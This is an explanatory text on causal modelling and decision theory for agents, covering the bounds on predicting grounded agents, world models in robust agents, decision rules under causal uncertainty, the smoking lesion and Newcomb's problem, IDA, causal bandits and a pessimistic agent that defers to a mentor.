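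An agent is grounded in an environment if its model correctly predicts the effects of all its decisions there:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d.

V stands for all the observed variables, P_d is their real distribution when the agent takes decision d, and P̂_d is their distribution in the agent's model. We assume that P̂_d = P_d for every decision d, which is reasonable for a system that learned by reinforcement learning and tried every decision often enough. The observer also knows P_d from watching the agent and the results.

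Grounding amounts to agreement under every policy, so an agent that uses any of the three dial models is grounded in the control room.

To predict what a grounded agent will do after a change, the observer needs the agent's preference gap between two decisions. This gap is the expected utility of one decision minus that of the other, calculated in the agent's model of the changed environment. The observer can rule out a decision if some alternative has higher expected utility in every model that fits the records. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

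### Two models of the same patients

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. A variable Z, which is 0 or 1, describes the patient's blood pressure. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe. The AI is grounded, so it knows how often each treatment works and how the results correlate with blood pressure.

Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The table lists the result of treatment 0 first, then the result of treatment 1.

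| Patient type | Z in training | Results in training | Z fixed at 1, first model | Z fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails / works | fails / works | fails / works |
| 2 | 0 | fails / works | fails / fails | works / fails |
| 3 | 0 | works / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
| 4 | 1 | works / works | works / works | works / works |
| 5 | 0 | fails / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
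| Success rate | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models reproduce the training results exactly, and in both, treatment 1 is better in training. With the second drug, treatment 1 is still better in the first model, but treatment 0 is better in the second model. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned can't tell which treatment it will choose.

The models agree about types 1 and 4, because those patients have Z=1 anyway and the second drug changes nothing for them. They disagree about types 2, 3 and 5, who never have Z=1 in the records.

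This is possible only because a patient's type is a hidden common cause of blood pressure and recovery. If the observer knew that blood pressure affected recovery and that the two had no hidden common cause, the patients with Z=1 in the records would be representative of everyone. Treatment 1 works on all of those patients and treatment 0 works on half of them, so the AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that the range of possible preference gaps also narrows under the weaker assumption that there is no hidden common cause among patients who share the same value of some other observed variable.

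### Bounds on the preference gap

Without such an assumption, the observer can still bound the preference gap. With treatment 0, 40% of patients have Z=1, and half of them recover. Fixing Z at 1 changes nothing for these patients. The records don't show how the other 60% would respond, so the success rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. With treatment 1, 40% have Z=1 and all of them recover, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.

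The gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The second model in the table reaches the bound of −0.4. A model in which treatment 1 works on all the missing patients and treatment 0 on none reaches the bound of −0.8. Since both bounds are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this calculation. Suppose an intervention fixes Z at z, and the agent observes nothing before deciding. The observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

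P_d(Z=z, Y=1) > P_d*(Z=z, Y=1) + 1 − P_d*(Z=z),

where Y=1 means success. The left side is the worst that d could do after the intervention, and the right side is the best that d* could do. If the condition fails for every d, there is a model that fits the records in which d* is at least as good as any alternative.

The condition is hard to meet. Suppose the decision doesn't affect Z, and let q be the share of training cases in which Z equals z. Dividing the condition by q shows that, among those cases, the success rate of d has to exceed that of d* by more than (1 − q)/q. If q is 0.8, a difference of more than 0.25 is enough. If q is one half or less, no difference is large enough, because success rates can't differ by more than 1. In the medical example q is 0.4, so no results would have let the observer rule out a treatment.

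When the agent observes something before deciding, the formula must also allow for the intervention changing which cases match that observation. The worst case for d then assumes that all the unseen cases match it and fail.

For the wedged dial, the same reasoning puts the chance of right pressure between 0.4 and 0.9 with the valve closed and between 0.6 and 0.9 with it open. After the penalty, the advantage of opening the valve is between −0.4 and 0.4. The gauge model gives 0.1 and the lever model gives about −0.04. An observer who considered only the named models would therefore conclude that the agent was nearly indifferent, but the records alone are also consistent with a strong preference in either direction.

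### More environments and vaguer changes

Theorem 2 covers agents grounded in several environments. Suppose an intervention will fix two variables, and each independently has the required value in half of the training cases. Both have the required values in only a quarter of cases, so the records don't show what would happen under the intervention in the other three quarters. If the agent was also grounded in an environment where somebody had already fixed one variable at its required value, both variables have the required values in half of the cases there, and only the other half remain undetermined.

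The observer can combine the worst case for one decision from one environment with the best case for the other decision from another. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding environments in this way never loosens the bounds. Their proof that no tighter bound exists covers only two environments that together fix every variable in the intervention.

These results assume that everyone knows what the intervention is. Theorem 3 concerns an agent that knows only that something about Z has changed. The records then allow any preference gap from −1 to 1. In the medical example, the change might reverse every patient's blood pressure. The records don't show how any patient would have responded at the opposite blood pressure. They therefore fit a model in which, after the reversal, treatment 0 works on everyone and treatment 1 on no one, but they also fit a model in which the treatments' effects are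 swapped.

Theorem 4 adds some information about the changed environment, namely how common each observation is there. Suppose a hospital plans to use the medical AI on older patients, 90% of whom have Z=1, compared with 40% in training. Nobody knows why the proportion is higher. The theorem gives lower bounds of about −0.55 for the gap in favour of treatment 1 and −1 for the gap in favour of treatment 0, among patients with Z=1. (The formula in the paper's main text has a sign reversed, but the version in the appendix gives these numbers.)

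Bellot and colleagues say that this bound isn't always tight, and here it is easy to improve. With Z fixed at 1, treatment 0 would fail on at most 80% of all patients. So at least 10% of the older patients have Z=1 and recover with it, a success rate of at least 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11. Treatment 1's success rate is at most 1, so the gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least −0.89.

### Imperfect agents

Real agents may not predict the effects of their decisions exactly. An agent is approximately grounded if its predictions are within some distance of the truth. A total variation distance of 0.1 lets the agent be wrong about the probability of any event by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues report that, at this distance, the bounds in the medical example fall from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88. They estimated the new bounds by sampling distributions close to the true one. The exact worst cases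 are slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9.

The agent may also have learned to pursue something other than the utility the observer sees. Suppose the AI uses its own measure of a healthy patient, which agrees with the intended measure at least 90% of the time when the intended measure indicates success. The bounds become −0.64 and −0.82. Even if the two measures agreed on every success, the first bound would be −0.6, since the AI might also count some failures as successes. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures relate, both bounds are −1.

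An agent may also fail to notice small differences in expected utility. The observer can then rule out a decision only if some alternative beats it by more than the smallest difference the agent can detect.

All these bounds assume that the agent maximises expected utility, at least roughly. Bellot and colleagues say the predictions would change for a system trained never to take actions that count as harmful, whatever their expected utility. The bounds also don't use anything the agent says. An observer could ask a language model what it would do if somebody fixed Z at 1, but its answer might not match its actual behaviour.

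### What an agent reveals by adapting

So far the observer has watched the agent only in the environments where it is grounded. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent also does well after many different interventions, its behaviour reveals its causal model.

In almost all causal influence diagrams with one decision and a known utility function, the agent's optimal policies under every mixture of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables upstream of the utility. A local intervention replaces the value of a variable with a function of that value, for instance by fixing the variable or swapping the two values of a binary variable. Hiding one of the agent's observations also counts. A mixture chooses between several local interventions at random. The agent knows which intervention is in force,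 or the probabilities in a mixture, but it cannot retrain.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the idea with an agent that chooses between two treatments while an experimenter varies how often each one works. The control room's alarm, which should sound only when the pressure is wrong, can show how to use the same idea to find a causal arrow.

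An experimenter keeps the valve closed and covers the dial so that the alarm can't read it. With probability α, the experimenter holds the dial up, and otherwise forces the pressure to be wrong. Let x be the chance of right pressure when the dial is held up, according to the alarm's model. The overall chance of right pressure is αx, so the best policy is to sound if αx is below one half and stay silent if it is above, which puts the switch at α = 1/(2x). If the alarm falls silent once α passes 0.625, x is 0.8 and the alarm models the dial as a lever. If it keeps sounding up to α = 1, x can't be more than 0.5, which fits the gauge and hidden-cause models.

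A further test separates the gauge model from the hidden-cause model. With the dial uncovered, someone tosses a coin to decide whether to force the pressure to be right or wrong. An alarm that models the dial as a gauge will rely on the reading, but one that uses the hidden-cause model has no reason to.

The theorem has several conditions.

- The agent's decision must not influence the utility by changing the environment. The alarm meets this condition but the valve doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions like the valve, but they don't prove it.
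- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. An agent that should do the same thing in every environment reveals nothing.
- The interventions must cover every common cause of the variables, including causes that the agent can't observe.
- "Almost all" leaves out some finely balanced cases. For example, if a variable changes only how widely the utility varies and never its average, it can't affect the best decision, so the agent's behaviour won't reveal it.

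The agent doesn't have to be optimal. If its regret (the shortfall from the best possible expected utility) is at most δ after every intervention, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, though weak causal arrows may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low.

Levine points out that the theorem doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents the model. The model is implicit in the policy, in the sense that somebody who knew the utility function could calculate the model from the agent's responses. If the observer knows neither the utility function nor the model, many combinations of the two would produce the same behaviour. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments the calculation would take if each one showed only a single action sampled from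 the agent's policy.

### What a general agent has to know

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that act over many steps. The environment has a finite number of states, its rules don't change, and the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

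An observer can then estimate p, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to another given state, with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If p is 0.7 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.09. The bound shrinks as the number of sub-goals grows, so even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

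To obtain the estimate, the observer offers the agent a choice of bets. In the control room, the agent might first commit to one of two goals and then open the valve 100 times. The first goal is to get the right pressure at most k times, and the second is to get it more than k times. An optimal agent picks the second goal when k is below 70 and the first when k is 70 or higher, which reveals that it expects the right pressure 70% of the time.

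Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its policy gives no useful bound on any of these probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. If δ were one half, an agent could choose between every pair of bets by tossing a coin and reveal nothing.

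Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough. Suppose the agent can aim for the right pressure r times in a row or the wrong pressure once. If an optimal agent prefers three right pressures to one wrong one, then p³ ≥ 1 − p, so p is at least 0.68. If it prefers one wrong pressure to four right ones, then p⁴ ≤ 1 − p, so p is at most 0.72.

The result holds even if the agent can't see the state of the environment. Without a deadline, an agent that acts at random will eventually make the required number of attempts, so it needs knowledge only to choose the bet. But this assumes that somebody defines success by the true state. As Cifuentes notes, an agent that is optimal only for goals about its observations may not need to know the true probabilities. If the designers can only define goals in terms of the dial, an agent could perform perfectly without learning anything about the pressure.

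The world model in these results is also narrower than a causal model, because it gives only the probability of each next state for each of the agent's own actions. If the agent can only open and close the valve, these tests can't tell the three dial models apart. If the agent could also move the dial, the same tests would show whether it expected that to change the pressure.

### Why the two lines of work agree

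Bellot and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour doesn't determine its causal model, while Richens and Everitt conclude that it does. Their conclusions differ because they consider observers who have seen different behaviour. A medical AI with the second model does as well in training as one with the first. But if the first model is true and somebody fixes Z at 1, the AI with the second model chooses treatment 0 and succeeds 20% of the time instead of a possible 80%. Its regret is 0.6, so Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't cover it.

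Training on the original records could have made it that kind of agent only by luck. The alarm example proves this. When the dial is covered again and α is 0.8, the probability that the pressure is right is 0.64 if the dial is a lever and 0.4 if it is a gauge. Sounding the alarm has a regret of 0.28 in the first case, and staying silent has a regret of 0.2 in the second. Sounding it with a probability of about 0.42 minimizes the worst-case regret, but the regret is still about 0.12 in both cases.

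Richens and Everitt also conclude that an agent can't learn a causal model, or adapt as if it had one, when its training data don't identify the model. In their example, a classifier that predicts a label from some features has to learn whether the label causes the features or the other way round to cope with known changes to either. Ordinary training data generally don't show this. Unlabelled examples collected after somebody has changed the labels could show it, because the distribution of features changes only if the labels affect them.

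The theorems about adaptable agents therefore give limited help with prediction, because extracting the model requires knowing how the agent responds to interventions, which is what the observer wanted to predict. Asking the agent about hypothetical interventions avoids this problem only if the agent would respond to real ones in the same way.

An observer who has good reason to believe that an agent adapts well can predict its behaviour by studying only the world, because such an agent's causal model must be close to the truth. If the engineer opens the panel and finds that the dial is a lever, they can predict that an adaptable agent will leave the valve closed once somebody wedges the dial up. This doesn't work for an agent known only to be grounded, because it may have modelled the lever as a gauge, and nothing in its training would have corrected that mistake.

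## Choosing an action while several causal models remain possible

An agent may know that it can't tell from its records whether a dial is a gauge or a lever, but still have to act. Suppose the valve is closed, the agent wants the right pressure, and it has time to either open the valve or force the dial up, but not both.

| Chance of right pressure | Gauge or hidden cause | Lever |
|---|---|---|
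| Open the valve | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Force the dial up, valve closed | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If there were time for both acts, the agent could open the valve and force the dial. Doing both gives 0.7 if the dial is a gauge and 0.86 if it is a lever, which is at least as good as either act alone in every model. Choosing only one act is harder because the better act depends on the model.

### Averages, worst cases and regrets

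An agent that averages over the models gives each one a probability and picks the act with the highest expected value. If the lever model has probability p, forcing the dial is worth 0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p = 0.5 + 0.3p, which exceeds the 0.7 from opening the valve only if p is above 2/3. Even an agent that thinks the dial is probably a lever, with p = 0.6, should open the valve, because forcing the dial instead would lose 0.2 if the lever model is wrong and gain only 0.1 if it is right.

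Averaging over the models ignores how the risks are correlated. An agent that runs a thousand identical control rooms with p = 0.7 expects 710 right pressures from forcing all the dials and 700 from opening all the valves, so it forces the dials. But if one dial is a gauge, they all are, so the agent has a 30% chance of getting only about 500 right pressures. Anyone who especially wants to avoid that outcome has to include the aversion in the utilities.

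The worst-case rule needs only a list of models, without probabilities. It compares the lowest value of each act, which is 0.7 for the valve and 0.5 for the dial, so the agent opens the valve. It would still open the valve if the valve gave 0.51 and forcing the dial gave 1 in the models where the dial is a lever. The rule also favours familiar acts. Every model that fits the records gives 0.7 for the valve, so adding such models to the list can't lower the valve's value. It can lower the dial's worst case, because the records alone allow any value from 0.4 to 0.9 for the dial. An agent whose familiar acts all worked badly would keep using them unless some new act was better even in its worst case.

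Another rule is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best act available in each model. Opening the valve has a regret of 0.1 if the dial is a lever, and forcing the dial has a regret of 0.2 if it isn't, so an agent following this rule opens the valve. Unlike a worst-case agent, it takes missed gains into account. If forcing a lever gave 0.95 instead of 0.8, opening the valve would have a regret of 0.25, and the agent would force the dial. With the original numbers, the agent could do better still by forcing the dial with probability 1/3 and otherwise opening the valve, which gives an expected regret of about 0.067 in every model.

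A weakness of the regret rule is that adding an option the agent rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose the agent could also use a power tool on the dial, which is certain to give the right pressure if the dial is a lever but does so only one time in ten if it is not. The largest regrets are now 0.3 for the valve, 0.2 for forcing the dial by hand and 0.6 for the power tool. If the agent has to pick one act outright, it switches from the valve to forcing the dial by hand, although it has learned nothing about the dial.

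### Where the probabilities come from

Averaging avoids that problem but needs a value for p, which can't be determined from the records. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's probability by the probability it gave the data, then rescales. Observationally equivalent models give the data the same probability, so the records never change their odds. An agent that starts out thinking that a gauge is three times as likely as a lever will still think so after a million readings.

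Giving every model equal probability doesn't solve this, because the probabilities depend on how the agent divides up the models. The lever model gets 1/3 if the agent lists the gauge, lever and hidden-cause models, and 1/2 if it lists only "lever" and "not a lever". If it lists five kinds of lever but one kind of gauge and one kind of hidden cause, the lever models get 5/7 in total, which is enough for the agent to force the dial.

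A less obvious problem concerns the numbers inside each model. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2018), in *Playing against Nature*, describe an agent that knows the causal graph but not the probabilities. It starts with a distribution over each variable's table of conditional probabilities and updates it after each decision. They leave the case of an unknown graph to future work. If an agent did compare graphs in this way, with a flat distribution over every table, the data could seem to favour one of two equivalent graphs. Suppose X is on half the time and Y is on nine times in ten. In the long run, the flat distributions favour Y → X over X → Y by

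(0.5 × 0.5)/(0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 2.8 to 1.

A flat distribution over P(X) and P(Y | X) isn't flat over P(Y) and P(X | Y), so an agent that uses flat distributions for both graphs starts with different expectations about the data under each. If the data then favor one graph, that isn't evidence about causation. The agent can avoid the problem by choosing distributions that imply the same expectations under both graphs. The problem doesn't arise for the dial, because exchanging the dial and the pressure leaves the data unchanged.

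A useful value of p therefore has to come from outside the log, for instance from how often similar dials in other control rooms have turned out to be levers.

Some agents act on a single model instead of averaging over the possible ones. *A Guiding Principle for Causal Decision Problems* (Gonzalez-Soto et al., 2018) proposes choosing the act with the highest P(Y=1 | do(a)), where Y=1 is the desired outcome. The agent builds a model from its current beliefs, treats it as true, and uses it to calculate this probability. In a simulation of a doctor choosing between a pill and surgery, the agent earned about as much reward as Q-learning, a standard method that learns from rewards without a causal model. In the control room, an agent that gave the lever model a probability of 0.6 and treated it as true would force the dial, expecting a 0.8 chance of success, although the chance averaged over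 the models is only 0.68.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Averaging over causal models is close to what causal decision theory recommends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the theory lets the probabilities of outcomes depend on an act causally, not merely as evidence. In the version that David Lewis (1981) set out in *Causal decision theory*, the agent divides its credence among dependency hypotheses. Each of these is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. The value of an act a is

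U(a) = Σ C(K) × V(a, K),

where C(K) is the agent's credence in hypothesis K, and V(a, K) is the value of doing a if K is true.

If the dial models serve as the dependency hypotheses, this formula gives 0.5 + 0.3p for forcing the dial. The models can serve this role even though they give only probabilities. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* notes that Lewis denied there is always a fact about what another act would have led to, but accepted that there are facts about the chances of its outcomes. Lewis also let the agent use coarser states, as long as learning the full hypothesis would not change the value of any act within any of those states. Here "lever" and "not a lever" are enough, because each act has the same outcome chances in the gauge model as in the hidden-cause model.

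Evidential decision theory instead recommends the act with the highest conditional expected utility, E(U | a). This quantity depends only on the joint distribution, so observationally equivalent models lead to the same recommendation among acts already in the data. In all three dial models, it is 0.7 for an open valve and 0.5 for a closed one. The recommendation to open the valve is also causally correct, because the agent sets the valve itself.

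The data include no cases in which the dial was forced. An agent that treats a forced reading as an observed one will expect 0.8 and prefer forcing the dial to opening the valve, but 0.8 is the lever model's prediction, and other models remain possible. Sequence models trained on other people's actions can make a similar mistake by treating their own actions as observed ones.

A careful evidentialist needn't make this mistake. "The dial is up" and "I have forced the dial up" are different propositions, and the records contain no cases of the second. If the agent represents the push as a separate decision, as Heckerman and Shachter recommend, its expected utility given the push is

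0.5 × P(not a lever | push) + 0.8 × P(lever | push).

Unless the agent's choice to push is evidence about the dial, this equals the causal average, so the evidentialist also needs a value for p.

### The smoking lesion

Evidential and causal decision theory can disagree when an act is evidence about something it doesn't affect. In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) treats this as confounding and also allows smoking to have some effect on cancer, which it doesn't have in the usual version.

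Suppose half of all people have the lesion. Of those with it, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Of those without it, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. Smoking makes no difference to either group's risk. Then 42% of smokers get cancer, compared with 18% of non-smokers. If smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer has a utility of −10, the expected utility is 1 − 4.2 = −3.2 for smokers and −1.8 for non-smokers, so not smoking is the better choice under evidential decision theory. But starting to smoke doesn't give anyone the lesion. Someone who doesn't know whether they have it faces a 30% risk either way, so under causal decision theory the expected utility is −2 for smoking and −3 for abstaining.

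If nobody has recorded the lesion, the same data fit a model in which smoking itself raises the risk from 18% to 42%. Evidential decision theory still recommends not smoking, and under this model causal decision theory does too. A causal decision-maker who is unsure which model is true should smoke only if the probability that smoking causes the cancer is below 5/12.

Some evidentialists reply that their theory doesn't recommend abstaining when the lesion causes both smoking and disease. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving. A person who notices the craving already has that evidence of the lesion, and among people with the same craving, smokers have the lesion no more often than non-smokers. Schulte and Poupart make the same point in their lemma about agents that observe all the causes of their own actions. Critics answer that the lesion might make people smoke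 through causes they can't notice.

Sjölander's model suggests another reply. The choices of people who follow either theory depend only on the theory and their beliefs. If the lesion influences neither, it can't influence their choices. The correlation between the lesion and smoking must then come from people who follow neither theory, and it's unclear why an evidentialist should use those people's cancer rates to predict their own risk.

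Sjölander asks which decision theory a policy-maker should want everyone to follow. He assumes that the theory affects people's utility only through their acts, and that its followers have correct beliefs about the quantity they are trying to maximise. He proves that causal decision theory then does at least as well on average as any theory under which everyone acts alike, including evidential decision theory. Personal decision theory, his term for maximising one's own counterfactual utility, does best of all. If smoking suited 60% of people and harmed the other 40%, everyone would smoke under causal decision theory, while under personal decision theory each person would do what suited them. But to follow personal decision theory, people would have to know how both choices would turn out for them, much as an agent would have to know in advance which way a reversing lever will work.

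The theorem assumes correct beliefs, which matters when several models remain possible. An evidentialist can get the correct E(U | a) from records alone, but a causal decision-maker can't get the effect of smoking from them. If smoking causes cancer and a causal decision-maker wrongly blames the lesion, they will smoke and get −3.2, while an evidentialist will get −1.8. So the theorem doesn't show that causal decision theory does better for agents that don't know the causal model.

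The other assumption fails in Newcomb's problem. A person can take only the first of two boxes, or both. The second box contains a small sum x, and a predictor has put a large sum z in the first only if it expected the person to leave the second. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, and evidential decision theory recommends taking only the first if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when people follow causal rather than evidential decision theory. By Sjölander's measure, causal decision theory does better only if Δ < x/z. With $1,000 in the second box and a possible $1,000,000 in the first, Δ would have to be below 1/1000.

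A defender of causal decision theory can say that this measure evaluates the effect of making people follow a theory, not the choice itself. When the person chooses, the boxes are already full or empty, and taking both always yields x more. Lewis took Newcomb's problem to show that decision theory needs causal distinctions. The issue doesn't arise with the dial, because nothing in the control room responds to predictions of what the agent will do.

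### Listing the possible effects of an action

The control room has few enough models to list by hand, but a system with hundreds of variables may have far too many equivalent graphs to list. In *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009) wanted to know which genes affect how much riboflavin (vitamin B2) a bacterium produces. They had measurements of gene activity but no experiments. Their method, known as IDA, has four steps.

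1. Estimate the Markov equivalence class of the true graph from the data. The result is a diagram with an arrow wherever all the graphs in the class agree on a direction, and a plain line wherever they disagree.
2. List the graphs in the class.
3. Calculate the effect of X on Y in each graph. If Y is a parent of X, the effect is zero. Otherwise, if the variables are jointly normal, the effect is the coefficient of X in a linear regression of Y on X and X's parents.
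4. Collect the results.

If all the results are positive, X must raise Y. The smallest absolute value is a lower bound on the size of the effect, and Maathuis and colleagues use it to rank genes for testing. The method assumes no hidden common causes and no dependencies that cancel out.

One of the paper's example models shows how much the graphs can disagree. In this model, X₂ raises both X₁ and X₃ by 0.8 per unit, and Y = −X₁ + 2X₂ − X₃ plus noise. The data determine the direction of every arrow into Y, but leave three possibilities for the directions of the other two arrows.

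| Graph | Effect of X₁ on Y | Effect of X₂ on Y |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ ← X₂ → X₃ (true) | −1 | 0.4 |
| X₁ → X₂ → X₃ | −0.04 | 1.2 |
| X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃ | −1 | 1.2 |

X₂ must therefore raise Y by at least 0.4 per unit, and X₁ must lower it, though perhaps by only 0.04. The ranking puts X₁ well below X₂ although X₁'s true effect is larger in magnitude, so a low rank may only mean that the estimated effect differs between graphs.

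Listing every graph is impractical for large systems. But *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) explains that it's enough to know which sets of parents X could have, because the effect of X depends on the graph only through X's parents. IDA tries each group of variables joined to X by plain lines, and rejects a group if making its members parents of X would create a new unshielded collider at X. In the example, X₂ could have no parents, X₁ alone or X₃ alone, but not X₁ and X₃ together. This shortcut doesn't count how many graphs give each effect, which matters for averaging over graphs but not for bounds.

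With limited data, the shortcut can return too many values, because parent sets that imply the same effect may give slightly different estimates. *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class* (2020) gives an example with four possible effects (3, 2, 1.8 and 0), for which IDA returned five estimates (2.9, 2.2, 2.1, 1.9 and 0). *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data in sparse high-dimensional settings* (2014) points out that the shortcut can also fail when someone intervenes on several variables at once. For example, X₁ might be a parent of X₂ in some graphs and a child of X₂ in others, but no graph contains both arrows. Combining the possible parents of each variable separately can therefore produce effects that don't occur in any graph.

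With the valve closed, forcing the dial up instead of down raises the chance of the right pressure by 0.6 if the dial is a lever and by nothing if it is a gauge. The lower bound on the improvement is therefore zero, so an agent that chose actions by this bound would have no reason to touch the dial.

### Which variables could be worth setting

An agent that can act repeatedly may find the best action by trial and error, but it helps to know which actions are worth trying. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and observes a reward, trying to minimise its total regret. In the structural causal bandits that Park and Lee study, an action can set any of the variables except the reward, or none of them. With nine binary variables, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 actions.

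A causal graph can rule out many intervention sets in advance, leaving only those that are minimal and possibly optimal. A minimal set contains no redundant variables. For example, if X₁ affects the reward only through X₂, setting both is no better than setting X₂ alone. A minimal set is possibly optimal if, in at least one model with the given graph, its best setting gives a higher expected reward than the best setting of every other minimal set.

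Setting a variable further from the reward can be better than setting the closest one. Suppose X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects the reward Y, and a hidden coin toss affects both X₂ and Y. X₁, X₂ and Y are each 0 or 1. On tails, X₂ copies X₁ and Y copies X₂. On heads, X₂ is the opposite of X₁ and Y is the opposite of X₂. Setting X₁ to 1 always makes Y equal 1, because the two reversals cancel. Setting X₂ overrides the first reversal, so Y equals 1 only half the time. In other models with the same graph, setting X₂ is better, so the agent has to consider each variable. It never needs to set both at once or leave both alone, so only four of the nine possible actions remain.

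Park and Lee extend this to an agent that knows the graph only up to Markov equivalence and allows for hidden common causes. They summarise the equivalent graphs in a partial ancestral graph, which has a circle at the end of an edge where some of the graphs have an arrowhead and others don't. The circles make it risky to check variables one at a time. Suppose A and B are each adjacent to Y but not to each other, and the data show that Y isn't a collider. A causes Y in some of the graphs and B causes Y in others, but no graph has both arrows. Setting A and B together is therefore never useful, although each might be useful alone. A criterion that Park and colleagues published in 2025 for excluding such sets has a counterexample, so the new paper uses a search instead.

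In one worked example, the algorithm determines whether {A, B} is possibly optimal in a graph with variables A, B, C, D and the reward Y.

1. It checks that A and B could each affect Y without going through the other. Both have an edge to Y that could be an arrow.
2. It resolves the circles at A. One option makes A a cause of B, C and Y. The algorithm confirms that at least one of the equivalent graphs fits this option, and works out what it implies for the other edges. It rejects another option because A would then have no path to Y.
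3. It resolves the one circle left at B by making B a cause of Y. There are no circles at Y.
4. It removes A and B and builds a "territory" around Y. It repeatedly adds any variable that might share a hidden cause with a member of the territory, and any effect of a member that can itself affect Y. This adds C and D.
5. It finds the direct causes of the territory that lie outside it. These are A and B, the set it started with, so {A, B} is possibly optimal in at least one of the graphs.

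Setting a variable inside the territory could break a useful link with a hidden cause, as setting X₂ did in the coin example. Setting the direct causes that lie outside the territory avoids that risk. The algorithm never has to resolve the circles at C and D, so it doesn't need to list every graph. Its worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of circles around the variables it examines.

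Park and Lee tested the method on six simulated systems. They ran each combination of system, action set and learning algorithm 100 times, with 50,000 rounds per run. The table shows results for three of the systems with Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that chooses each action with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best.

| Variables, including the reward | All actions | Actions kept | Regret with all actions | Regret with actions kept |
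|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81 | 11 | 200 | 23 |
| 6 | 243 | 89 | 970 | 625 |
| 10 | 19,683 | 54 | 4,930 | 31 |

Park and Lee found that keeping only the possibly optimal sets gave the lowest average regret in all six systems, with both learning algorithms they tried. Removing actions doesn't always lower regret. In one system, a less selective filter cut 2,187 actions to 627 but raised one algorithm's regret from about 4,195 to 4,375. Park and Lee gave the agent the correct partial ancestral graph, but an agent that had to estimate the graph from data might make a mistake and discard the best action.

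In the control room, this reasoning keeps two sets, the valve alone and the valve together with the dial. If the agent can try only one of them, it needs another rule to choose between them. The method also keeps an action even if it would be disastrous in every graph but one, so the agent may try it.

### Pessimism and deferral to a human

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that leaves risky experiments to a human mentor. The agent gives every world-model a probability, which it updates by Bayes' rule. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

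Suppose the agent gives the lever model a probability of 0.9, the gauge model 0.06 and the hidden-cause model 0.04. With β = 0.8 it considers only the lever model and forces the dial, but if β is raised to 0.95 it also considers the gauge model and opens the valve instead. A low β can make this agent less cautious than one that averages over the models. If the lever model has a probability of 0.6 and β is 0.5, the agent considers only the lever model and forces the dial, although averaging favours the valve.

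At each step, the agent also decides whether to let the mentor act instead. It draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The agent defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

If the same choice comes up at every step, a sufficiently pessimistic agent in the control room has a worst-case value of 0.7. When it draws the lever model and a mentor who forces the dial, it calculates a value of 0.8 for the mentor, so it defers if the margin is below 0.1. With a margin drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, Cohen and Hutter's example, it defers in one in twenty such draws. Disagreement between the models makes deferring more likely when it lowers the agent's worst-case value, because the agent can still draw an optimistic model to evaluate the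 mentor.

If the mentor forces the dial, the agent sees what happens to the pressure, and the lever model is no longer equivalent to the others. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. But if the mentor never touches the dial, the agent may never learn what it does. The proof shows that the most probable models come to predict the consequences of the agent's own actions correctly, but their predictions about actions it doesn't take can still differ. The agent can keep opening the valve and getting 0.7, as the mentor would, even if forcing the dial would give 0.8.

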